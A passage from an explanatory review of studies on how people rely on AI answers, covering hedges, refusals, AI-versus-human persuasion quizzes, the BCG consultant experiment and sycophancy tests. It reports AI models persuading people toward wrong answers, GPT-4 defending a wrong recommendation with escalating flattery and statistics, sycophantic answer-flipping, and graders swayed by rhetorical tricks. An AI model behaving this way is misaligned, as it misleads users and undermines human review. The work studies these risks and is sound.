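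The argument diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any marking, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have examined the diagram instead of outside sources. The scores came from the same model that had produced the wrong answers, and using them to save time would be reasonable only if they were a good guide to the truth.

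The bar for the whole answer, the closest of these designs to "I'm not sure", did not reproduce the gain in accuracy that Kim and colleagues found. It made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change what they answered or how much they checked. The researchers had not selected answers for which the model's scores were accurate, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. The participants were also wary to begin with. They often searched or opened links even when the answers had no marking, and many said they already knew that AI systems make things up.

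### Withholding the answer

A system can also stay silent when it is unsure. This removes the risk that someone will follow a bad answer, but it may change how people treat the answers it does give.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Half of them had an AI that always gave advice.

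The other participants were told beforehand that their AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. For two decisions in the middle of the session, it displayed "No advice available." The researchers then compared how often people in each condition accepted advice on the last two decisions, where the AI behaved identically.

The effect of abstaining depended on how much people thought they knew about money. Among the 30% who rated their own skills highest, acceptance rose from 38% with the AI that always advised to 53% with the one that sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, it fell from 73% to 68%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to mental effort. They argue that abstaining spares people who trust their own judgement some of the work of reconciling it with the AI's, but doesn't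 help people who feel lost, because they still have to make the decision.

Two features of the design make the gain among self-rated experts harder to interpret. While one AI was silent, the other recommended a different but equally good option, whatever the person had chosen. People who had already chosen well therefore saw it suggest a pointless change, which may have made them less receptive. The last two recommendations were also always for an option the person had not chosen, even when their own choice was just as good, so accepting more advice did not necessarily mean making better decisions.

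A refusal is more frustrating when someone wants a fact. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated 18 replies to general questions on topics such as health and law. Depending on the group, the AI refused zero, two or four questions, with or without a reason such as "I found conflicting information". Half of the other replies were true and half were invented.

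People could tell that the invented answers were less accurate, but still found them more satisfying than refusals. Judging from the paper's averages, true answers scored roughly 3.8 out of 5 and invented ones 3.0. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 when the AI refused twice, but made no significant difference when it refused four times. If users rate a false answer above an honest refusal, developers who train on user ratings have another reason to let their models guess.

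Nahar and colleagues also found that refusals did not make the AI's remaining answers seem more trustworthy. People's accuracy ratings for both true and invented answers stayed about the same however often the AI refused. This was reasonable, because half of the remaining answers were false in every group. But even if a system refused only when it was likely to be wrong, people might not trust its answers more, at least at first.

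### Warnings about AI in general

Most chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every conversation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 people. One group saw only the standard line. Four other groups first read cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad health answer. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some groups also read about how language models work. Everyone then viewed the same five sample conversations about health.

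Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how models work had no clear additional effect. People's confidence about when to use AI averaged 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. But among people who knew more about AI, those who saw the cards felt surer of when to use it than those who saw only the standard line.

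Lower trust would help people who trusted AI too much, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answer to check. Zhou, Tu and colleagues did not have people act on any answers, so the effect on overreliance is unknown. They also had no group without a warning, so they couldn't test whether the standard warning has any effect. The closest test of that is Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, which worked on logic questions but not on questions about jars. Its effect might also fade for someone who sees it many times a day.

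### How often doubt has to fall on wrong answers

A signal of doubt helps readers pick out wrong answers only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A warning under every answer can't do this, and neither could the random hedges in the medical experiment or the random silences in the finance experiment. Such signals can still prompt people to check, which helps when people have a better source and the system is often wrong. When the system is more accurate, the signals mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

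Hedges may not be useful enough even when most of them fall on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the system chose when to hedge, and most of its hedges were on wrong turns, where people's acceptance fell from 57% to 41%. On the right turns that it hedged by mistake, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. As a result, people accepted about five fewer wrong turns and about five fewer right ones, though these numbers are too small to be more than suggestive.

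The medical experiment allows a rough estimate of how well a system has to place its hedges. Suppose that a hedge reduces acceptance of right answers by one amount (the loss) and acceptance of wrong answers by another (the gain). Hedging then makes readers more accurate if the share of hedged answers that are wrong is greater than:

break-even share = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

For "It's not clear", the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, so at least 43% of the hedged answers have to be wrong for the hedge to help overall. For "I'm not sure", the loss was 3.7 points and the gain 8.4, which gives a threshold of 31%. Half of the hedged answers in the experiment were wrong, so both hedges met their thresholds. A system that is wrong only 10% of the time would have to hedge wrong answers about seven times as often as right ones to reach 43%, and four times as often to reach 31%. These figures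 don't account for "I'm not sure" seeming to make people warier of other replies too. People might also respond more strongly to hedges that had proved reliable.

Current models fall well short of those ratios when nobody asks them to express doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a ratio of 2.2. The questions were hard enough that 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, so the hedges would have helped readers overall. If a model with the same ratio were wrong only 10% of the time, about 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong, and either hedge would lead readers away from more correct answers than wrong ones. The models also rarely mentioned when a question lacked information they needed, which matters when, for example, a clerk asks about holiday pay without naming the country.

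## A chatbot against paid human persuaders

In most of the experiments so far, people read one answer and could not argue with it. In a live chat, both an AI system and a person can respond to doubts and keep arguing their case. In February 2025, researchers compared the two in an online quiz with 1,242 people in the United States. About 350 acted as persuaders, 180 took the quiz alone, and the rest took it while chatting with a partner. The partner was either one of the human persuaders or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic.

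Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a civilization called the Shiamesh, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether petrol would be cheaper in two weeks. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. They chatted for two or three minutes before answering.

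Everyone earned £5. The 50 most persuasive persuaders and the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner each got another £10, which gave the persuaders a reason to try hard and the quiz takers a reason to avoid being fooled.

| | Claude | Human persuader | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the answer the partner argued for | 67.5% | 59.9% | – |
| The same, when that answer was right | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
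| The same, when that answer was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Score when the partner argued for right answers | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Score when the partner argued for wrong answers | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

The first three rows show what the researchers call compliance, and Claude's lead is statistically significant in all three. Compliance and scores don't match exactly because nobody knew the answers to the forecasting questions yet. The researchers judged compliance on those questions by the recent trend and scores by what later happened.

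Some people would have given the same answer without any persuasion, so the scores better show how much the persuaders misled them. People on their own got 30% of answers wrong. This rose by 8 points when a human argued for the wrong answer and by 15 points when Claude did. Claude was therefore about twice as effective at misleading people, although they still resisted it most of the time.

The researchers also compared the results without 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly without help. Claude's lead over the human persuaders when arguing for right answers shrank to 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Its lead when arguing for wrong answers stayed at about 10 points.

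A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, gave weaker results. The researchers recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the earlier ones on the questions that both experiments used. Overall compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans, a difference that could be chance. Compliance was significantly higher with DeepSeek only when the persuaders argued for wrong answers, at 34.7% compared with 28.2% for humans. Quiz takers still scored lower when DeepSeek argued for wrong answers, at 58% compared with 75% for people on their own.

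### How much of the lead came from wording

The researchers used mediation analysis to look for the source of Claude's lead. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step, here a feature of the persuader's writing. It multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = difference in the feature between Claude and humans × change in compliance that goes with one more unit of the feature

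Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers, such as "absolutely" and "completely", per 100 words than the human persuaders did. Among quiz takers with the same kind of partner, each extra maximizer per 100 words was associated with about 10 points more compliance. Multiplying the two gives about 1.5 points, or about a fifth of Claude's 7.6-point lead.

The researchers also tested word count, emotional tone, and the density of hedges and boosters. When they put these four features and maximizers into one model, only maximizers explained a share of Claude's lead that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude hedged less than the humans, partly because its instructions forbade disclaimers. But quiz takers whose persuaders hedged more were no less likely to comply, so the lack of hedges explained none of Claude's lead.

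This suggests that maximizers may have helped persuade people, but it doesn't show that they did, because nobody assigned them at random. A persuader might write "absolutely" because the quiz taker already agrees. Length may well have mattered more than any choice of words. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans averaged 14. The best estimate is that length accounted for 4.8 points of the effect, more than three times as much as maximizers, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero.

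The difference is also so small that a direct effect is hard to believe. Claude wrote about 700 words over the whole quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words comes to about one extra maximizer across ten conversations. Maximizers probably tended to appear alongside something else that persuaded people, such as bolder claims. DeepSeek used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive.

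The word lists were also crude. The list of maximizers had only eight words, and none of the three lists included "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the sample conversations. The list of hedges included "about" and "would", which often don't express doubt. The result for hedges is therefore weak evidence against Wu and colleagues' experiment, which varied the tone directly and found that hedged answers persuade less than plain ones.

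In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations with newer models and stronger human persuaders. People in the UK discussed a government policy with an AI system or a human and rated their support for it before and after. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions, and could earn bonuses for doing well against the AI. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans, even though they used fewer maximizers and boosters. They also used fewer hedges, but adjusting for all three did not reduce their lead.

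The researchers then limited the AI systems to human speed and length, so that they wrote about 55 words per message after a delay of about 92 seconds, instead of 294 words almost at once. After eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the debaters trailed the unrestricted systems by 4.1 points on a 100-point scale but tied with the restricted ones.

Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so this is better evidence of a cause than a mediation analysis. It can't separate the effects of length, speed and content, since the restricted systems also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Opinions about policy may respond differently from quiz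 answers, but these results suggest that Claude's lead in the quiz came more from how much it wrote than from its maximizers.

### What a recognised error costs

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's influence fell at a similar rate, while the humans' influence stayed level.

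About three quarters of the decline came from questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer. Compliance fell by 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for the wrong answer and by 0.5 points, which could be chance, when it argued for the right one. Both models repeated the same rhetorical patterns more than humans did, so people may have tired of Claude's style, but that should have reduced compliance with its right arguments just as much.

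The researchers examined people who had recognised a wrong argument, meaning that they stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer after Claude had argued against it. Their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before they recognised a wrong argument to 60.5% afterwards, about the level of compliance with the human persuaders. With DeepSeek, it fell from 67.0% to 57.4%.

People who recognise wrong arguments probably know more than others, so they might have resisted later arguments anyway. But the same would be true of people with human partners, whose compliance hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. The difference doesn't seem to come from knowing that the partner was a machine, because about half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and their compliance with wrong arguments didn't decline significantly.

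Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found that an adviser's record mattered more when the adviser was an AI. In one of their four experiments, people discussed five reasoning questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the right answer after each conversation. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with them. GPT-5 persuaded them over 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, but only 55% if it had been right on two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

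One possible reason is that people expect a machine to keep performing as it has so far. Another is that the human advisers, who often knew little about the questions, explained even their correct answers badly and so got less credit for them. Lost trust may also return. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research in which obvious errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it.

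### When nobody reveals the right answer

Quiz takers learned the right answers only at the end, so they could tell that Claude was wrong only when they already knew better. This happened often, since people scored 70% alone and half of the arguments were for wrong answers. The payroll clerk, however, asks her chatbot about rules she doesn't know. A wrong answer about holiday pay may not be discovered until a former employee complains months later, if it is discovered at all.

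To test what happens without that knowledge, Jones and colleagues wrote questions on which students did no better than chance. Each student discussed four of them with GPT-4.5, which was either always right or always wrong, and then a fifth on which it disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students adopted its answer to the fifth question.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
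|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, told the truth each time | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, never told | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of their answer, told the truth each time | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of their answer, never told | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments. The last two come from a single experiment with random assignment, in which the fifth question was always one the student had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence on average. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time. With the first, 48% of students gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% with the second, though this difference could be chance.

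Feedback also had a drawback. After students had seen the assistant answer four questions correctly, two thirds of them accepted its wrong answer to the fifth. A good record is usually a sound reason to trust an adviser, as Sah and colleagues' participants did, but people can't tell from it which answer will be wrong.

The students noticed some of the errors. When they had strong views of their own and received no feedback, they agreed with false arguments less often than with true ones during the first four conversations. In the second experiment, they also rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But these doubts didn't make them warier on the last question.

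Quiz takers, by contrast, grew warier without any feedback, probably because they could check many arguments against facts they were sure of. Jones and colleagues deliberately had students discuss as many questions they had confidently got wrong as ones they had confidently got right, so a disagreement was little help in working out who was mistaken.

A simple calculation shows how much can go wrong before a user learns to be careful. If a user recognises a fixed share of wrong answers, then on average:

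wrong answers missed before the first one recognised = (1 − share recognised) ÷ share recognised

A clerk who recognises one in five of a chatbot's wrong answers will, on average, miss four before she catches one. If she recognises one in twenty, she will miss 19. These numbers depend only on how often she recognises errors, so with a more accurate chatbot she would miss just as many before catching one, but they would accumulate more slowly.

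An employer could shorten that wait by telling staff which of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues gave feedback right after each conversation, so it is uncertain how well a correction would work months later, when the clerk may not remember the answer or how sure it sounded.

### Advice that convinced people but did not change what they gave

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision that, unlike choosing the right answer in a quiz, could cost people their own money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including those who gave the advice, and everyone knew whether their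 adviser was supposed to be a human or an AI.

People rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy than the human ones (5.6 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and found their advice more convincing by a similar margin. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out an effect. Judging from the precision of its estimates, AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raised them by about £1.

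The advisers had no instructions to push donations up or down, which may explain much of this result. When they suggested an amount, the AI advisers averaged £36.70 and the human advisers £35.90. The AI advisers also endorsed what the person was already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. People can find a well-argued case for their own plan very convincing and have no reason to change that plan.

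An AI system told to seek donations can change how much people give. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They compared it with 18 professional canvassers, paid £140 an hour, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Relative to a chat about something else, Claude raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The £1 at stake was much less than £97, and neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

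Ratings can therefore overstate an adviser's influence as well as understate it, as they did in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing study. A workplace chatbot usually isn't instructed to persuade anyone, so it is more like the advisers in the donation study than the persuaders in the quiz. But the people in the donation study already had a plan for dividing their prize, and the clerk has no plan, so the chatbot's answer can influence her more.

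## Consultants who challenged GPT-4's recommendation

Unlike the people who took the quiz or decided on a donation, the participants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) did tasks much like their usual work. They were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. In May and June 2023, some did the tasks with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and others did them without it.

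About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, in which they developed an idea for a new shoe. Those who used it worked faster and gave better answers. The other 373 worked on a case the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the material. They had up to an hour to advise the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

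The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. The results counted towards bonuses, so the consultants had a reason to get the answer right. Business students and other BCG consultants, who did not know which brand was correct, then scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
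|---|---|---|---|
| Number of consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence score (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Score when the brand was right | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Score when the brand was wrong | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

Consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand less often but wrote more convincing recommendations. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7, compared with about 6 for right ones written without it. A manager who judged recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong one. The figures in the last two rows are approximate because they are the average for people without AI plus the estimated effect of GPT-4, and only 20 people without AI chose the wrong brand.

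The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from confident wording, because no group saw the same recommendation in a different tone. GPT-4's analysis would also have been wrong in any tone. Consultants who used GPT-4 finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner on average, so some may have missed the details in the interviews because they read less closely.

### What GPT-4 wrote when consultants questioned it

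BCG's platform recorded every prompt and reply. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues used these logs in their working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader* to study what happened when consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output by questioning it in the chat. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the experiment. The study covered 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, according to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from MIT's business school.

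Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for the clothing case, so the 72 seem to be those who questioned its output. The 4,339 prompts probably come from all 244, which would be about 18 each in roughly half an hour. If they came only from the 72, each would have written about 60 in that time.

Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, counts 132 attempts at validation, about 3% of the prompts. On these figures, about 70% of the consultants never questioned GPT-4 in the chat. Some of them may have checked its answer against the files, which would not be recorded in the logs.

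Randazzo and colleagues sorted the consultants' challenges into three kinds: checking a fact (asking where a growth figure came from, for example), exposing an inconsistency (pointing out that an interview contradicts the figure) and pushing back (arguing for another brand). They then looked for 14 persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies and grouped them under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologising for an error while calling it minor, and setting out calculations at length. Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons and precise-looking figures. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the consultant, copying their language and writing "we".

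According to Walsh, if a consultant objected that one of the interviews contradicted GPT-4's choice of brand, GPT-4 would typically keep its choice and add more statistics to support it. If the consultant objected again, it might reply "You are correct in your assessment", apologise and promise that it had been thorough, but still recommend the same brand. If the consultant persisted, it would use a wider range of appeals, presenting itself as a reliable analyst, restating its logic and building rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

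Little of this involves confident words like "definitely". The early replies mainly added material, and an apology sounds less certain than a plain assertion. If the replies persuaded people, their length and detail may have mattered more than their tone, as they seem to have in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

### Persuasion or an answer to the question

The coding makes it hard to tell persuasion from ordinary explanation. Many consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its analysis, which it could hardly do without giving figures and reasons, and these count as appeals to logic. It would presumably have written much the same to defend a correct answer. To show that GPT-4 replies differently when users challenge an error, the researchers would have to compare these replies with its replies to people who questioned correct answers.

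Walsh quotes one GPT-4 reply that illustrates the difficulty: "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". The researchers treat this as deflecting responsibility, but if the consultant had not yet pasted in the spreadsheet, the reply was accurate and useful.

The evidence for escalation also comes from few people. If 72 consultants made 132 attempts, at most 30 of them could have made three or more, unless a single attempt could run over several messages. Those who persisted were probably dissatisfied with GPT-4's earlier replies, since a consultant who got a proper correction had no reason to object again. The longest exchanges may therefore overstate GPT-4's usual tendency to defend its answers. Skills4Good AI reports that GPT-4 escalated in all 132 cases "without exception", but the company sells protection against the problem and so has an interest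 in presenting it as universal.

### Whether the replies changed anyone's decision

Many organisations keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes in Walsh's article that this "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That follows only if GPT-4's replies make people accept answers they would otherwise have rejected. Walsh describes what GPT-4 wrote but gives no measure of how it affected the consultants' final recommendations. The description of the researchers' own article, *Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review more cautiously states that the flood of data could lead people to override their own judgement.

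The results of the main experiment can't fill this gap. About 85 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand, and those 85 could include all 72 who questioned it or none of them. Even a comparison between the 72 and the other 172 would be hard to interpret, because consultants chose whether to question GPT-4. Careful people may question an answer more often, but so may people who are struggling with the case.

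A better test would randomly assign some consultants to question the model in the chat and others to reread the interviews, then compare their final choices. It would need cases where the model was right as well as cases where it was wrong, because a review method that led people to reject every recommendation would also be useless.

Many consultants in the experiment overcame GPT-4's error. Although the case was designed to mislead GPT-4, 71% of the consultants who used it without taking the course chose the right brand, as did 60% of those who took the course. GPT-4's first answer alone would presumably have been right much less often. But consultants without AI did better still, at 84.5%. These figures imply that GPT-4 misled at least about 16% of the consultants who would have been right alone, and at least about 29% in the group that took the course. The shares would be higher if GPT-4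 also corrected some consultants who would have been wrong.

Human review was therefore better than no review but worse than having consultants do the analysis themselves. That is a serious problem for a firm that uses GPT-4 on similar cases. The result doesn't show that arguing with the model caused the errors, since consultants could have gone wrong by accepting its first answer without challenging it.

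Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, doubts that the case has a correct answer. If it has none, GPT-4's defence of its choice was reasonable. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose one brand, compared with the 33% or so expected from guessing among three. The material therefore seems to favour that brand, at least to people trained in BCG's way of analysing a business.

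### Models that give way too easily

Downes also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023. Tests of some later models found a different problem called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models often dropped an answer when a user objected, whether or not the answer was right. A casual but assertive objection changed the answer 84.5% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer 93.9% of the time when the user asked only whether it was sure.

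A high rate of change could be good or bad, depending on which answers change. The researchers therefore also calculated:

correction rate = share of wrong answers changed − share of right answers changed

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 payroll questions and gets 80 right. When a clerk questions every answer, the chatbot changes 18 of the 20 wrong answers (90%) and 64 of the 80 right ones (80%), for a correction rate of 10 points. Only 22% of the changed answers were originally wrong, compared with 20% of all the answers, so the clerk learns almost nothing from a change about whether the original answer was wrong.

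A model that defended every answer would be no more informative than one that always gave way. Its reaction to a challenge is useful only if it changes wrong answers much more often than right ones. For this reason, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests models with some objections that would correct them and others that would mislead them.

In *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith cite research on sycophancy as further support for the BCG finding, such as a study in which 11 AI models endorsed users' actions much more often than people did. But an overly agreeable model would have dropped its recommendation when a consultant objected. The two findings are similar only in tone, because GPT-4 flattered the consultants and told them they were right but did not change its conclusion.

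The way people objected may explain part of the difference. A model may be more likely to defend a recommendation when asked to justify it than when someone asserts a different answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 changed its answer in response to a simple question. The models were also trained differently, and a business recommendation based on pages of figures may be harder to reverse than a short answer. Neither study reliably shows how the models of late 2026 behave, so an employer would have to test its own model on cases where the right answer is known.

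### Checking outside the conversation

Randazzo and colleagues recommend that professionals check the model's answers outside the chat, or, as quoted by Skills4Good AI, "move validation outside the conversational loop". This advice applies whether or not the model's rhetoric works, because when a model defends an answer using the same material and the same misreading of it, the user gets more text but no independent evidence. For example, one lawyer asked a chatbot to confirm its own answer and took its assurance as a check.

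The strongest support for outside checks is that most of the consultants without AI found the right answer using only the spreadsheet and the interviews. The medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues also supports such checks, since the group without AI did best there too.

Outside checks take time, however. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes, so repeating the whole analysis would use up all the time GPT-4 had saved. A narrower check could be faster. A consultant could list the facts the recommendation depends on and look for each one in the files, including any interview that conflicts with the spreadsheet. The payroll clerk's check is easier because one paragraph of the staff handbook may answer her question.

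Opening a new chat is a weaker outside check. *Challenging the Evaluator* recommends that users who want to correct a model do this and present the answer as something to evaluate. The model then has no earlier argument to continue and no objecting user to agree with. But it may still overlook the same detail in the interviews, especially if the user pastes in only the recommendation without the files.

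### Asking for neutral wording

Walsh also reports advice to ask for "neutral, academic" replies instead of confident ones. The experiments on tone support this only modestly. Neutral wording might encourage people to check, as it seems to have done for Park and colleagues' readers, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong recommendation would still be just as persuasive. An academic style could even make it look better researched.

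The BCG experiment also gives a reason not to rely on skilful prompting. Of the consultants who took the prompting course, 60% chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 but not the course. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the course covered prompting in general, not neutral wording. Still, there was no sign that the training helped consultants notice when GPT-4 was wrong.

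### A second model as critic

The researchers propose that organisations use other language models, which Walsh calls "judge agents", to check the first one's output for faults. Unlike the consultants, these models don't get tired, and an employer can run them on every answer instead of waiting for someone to become suspicious. Ferrazzi and Smith likewise argue that a separate model, reviewer or structured test should do the checking. Their example is Scout, a commercial platform with a dedicated critic, but the evidence they offer is a statement from one of its executives.

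A critic model helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong recommendations in 100 cases, and the critic catches 70% of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none of them, it catches 14 and leaves 6. If it misreads the files in the same way in half of those 20 cases, it catches only 7 and leaves 13. Using a critic from a different developer might reduce the overlap, but both models can still make the same error when a spreadsheet looks complete but isn't.

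The critic's instructions also matter. The main danger in the clothing case was an omission, a recommendation that ignored what the interviews revealed. When Park and colleagues asked a language model to check reasoning for errors, it found 31% of omissions, and 79% once the instructions defined each type of flaw. A critic for the clothing case would probably do better if the firm told it to compare the recommendation with every interview instead of just asking for criticism.

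Critics may be open to persuasion too. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) describes how flattery, appeals to authority and other rhetorical cues can bias language models that grade answers. A firm could limit this by giving the critic the recommendation and the source files but not the chat in which the first model defended the recommendation. The firm would also have to count how often the critic objects to sound recommendations, because consultants may stop reading its objections after many false alarms.

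## When wrong AI answers make people surer of themselves

The consultants who questioned GPT-4 had begun to doubt it, but someone who feels sure of a chatbot's answer has no reason to question it or to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people typed answers to six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

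The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, because a model that learns from text is likely to invent them. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost every question wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the same questions right, although all three failed to identify the vehicle that the character Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

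### How "I don't know" almost disappeared

In the first experiment, some participants could send each question to the AI and read its short reply before answering, while the others had no AI. The AI failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so the researchers switched to recorded replies for a replication and all later experiments. They had three recorded replies for each question and showed one at random.

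In the last three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer. In one of these experiments, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Another left out the ratings and included a reminder of the payments at every question. In the final one, the AI's reply appeared beside every question whether or not people asked for it.

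| Experiment | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Replication (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Confidence ratings (812), no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence ratings, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment reminders (843), no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment reminders, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
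| Advice shown unasked (853), no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown unasked, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, and people without it 27.5%. The AI led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment with payment reminders, people with no money at stake gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions without AI and about 88 with it. At most 30 of those 48 extra errors replaced an "I don't know", so at least 18 replaced right answers.

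Most people seem to have copied the replies. One of the 18 recorded replies (that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green) counted as right. Another described the football team's kit as white with dark blue trim, and anyone who wrote only "white" would have earned credit. Someone who copied every reply would have scored between 6% and 11% on average, and the groups that had AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

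People with AI were also much more confident. With no money at stake, their confidence averaged 75.9%, compared with 29.6% for people without AI. People without AI were right 28% of the time, which roughly matched their confidence, but people with AI were right only 10% of the time. The average without AI includes people who withheld an answer and presumably gave low ratings, but even if they had all reported zero confidence, the average for the remaining answers would have been only about 36%.

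### What money changed

With these payments, answering a question earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment with payment reminders, people without AI were right on about 45% of the questions they chose to answer, so they lost an average of 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI were right on only 17% of those they answered and lost about 36 cents.

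Money made people somewhat more willing to withhold an answer. In the experiment with reminders, the increase was significant for people with and without AI. When advice appeared unasked, the increase was significant only for people with AI, and in the experiment with confidence ratings it was significant for neither group. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect, but found no sign of that in any of the three experiments.

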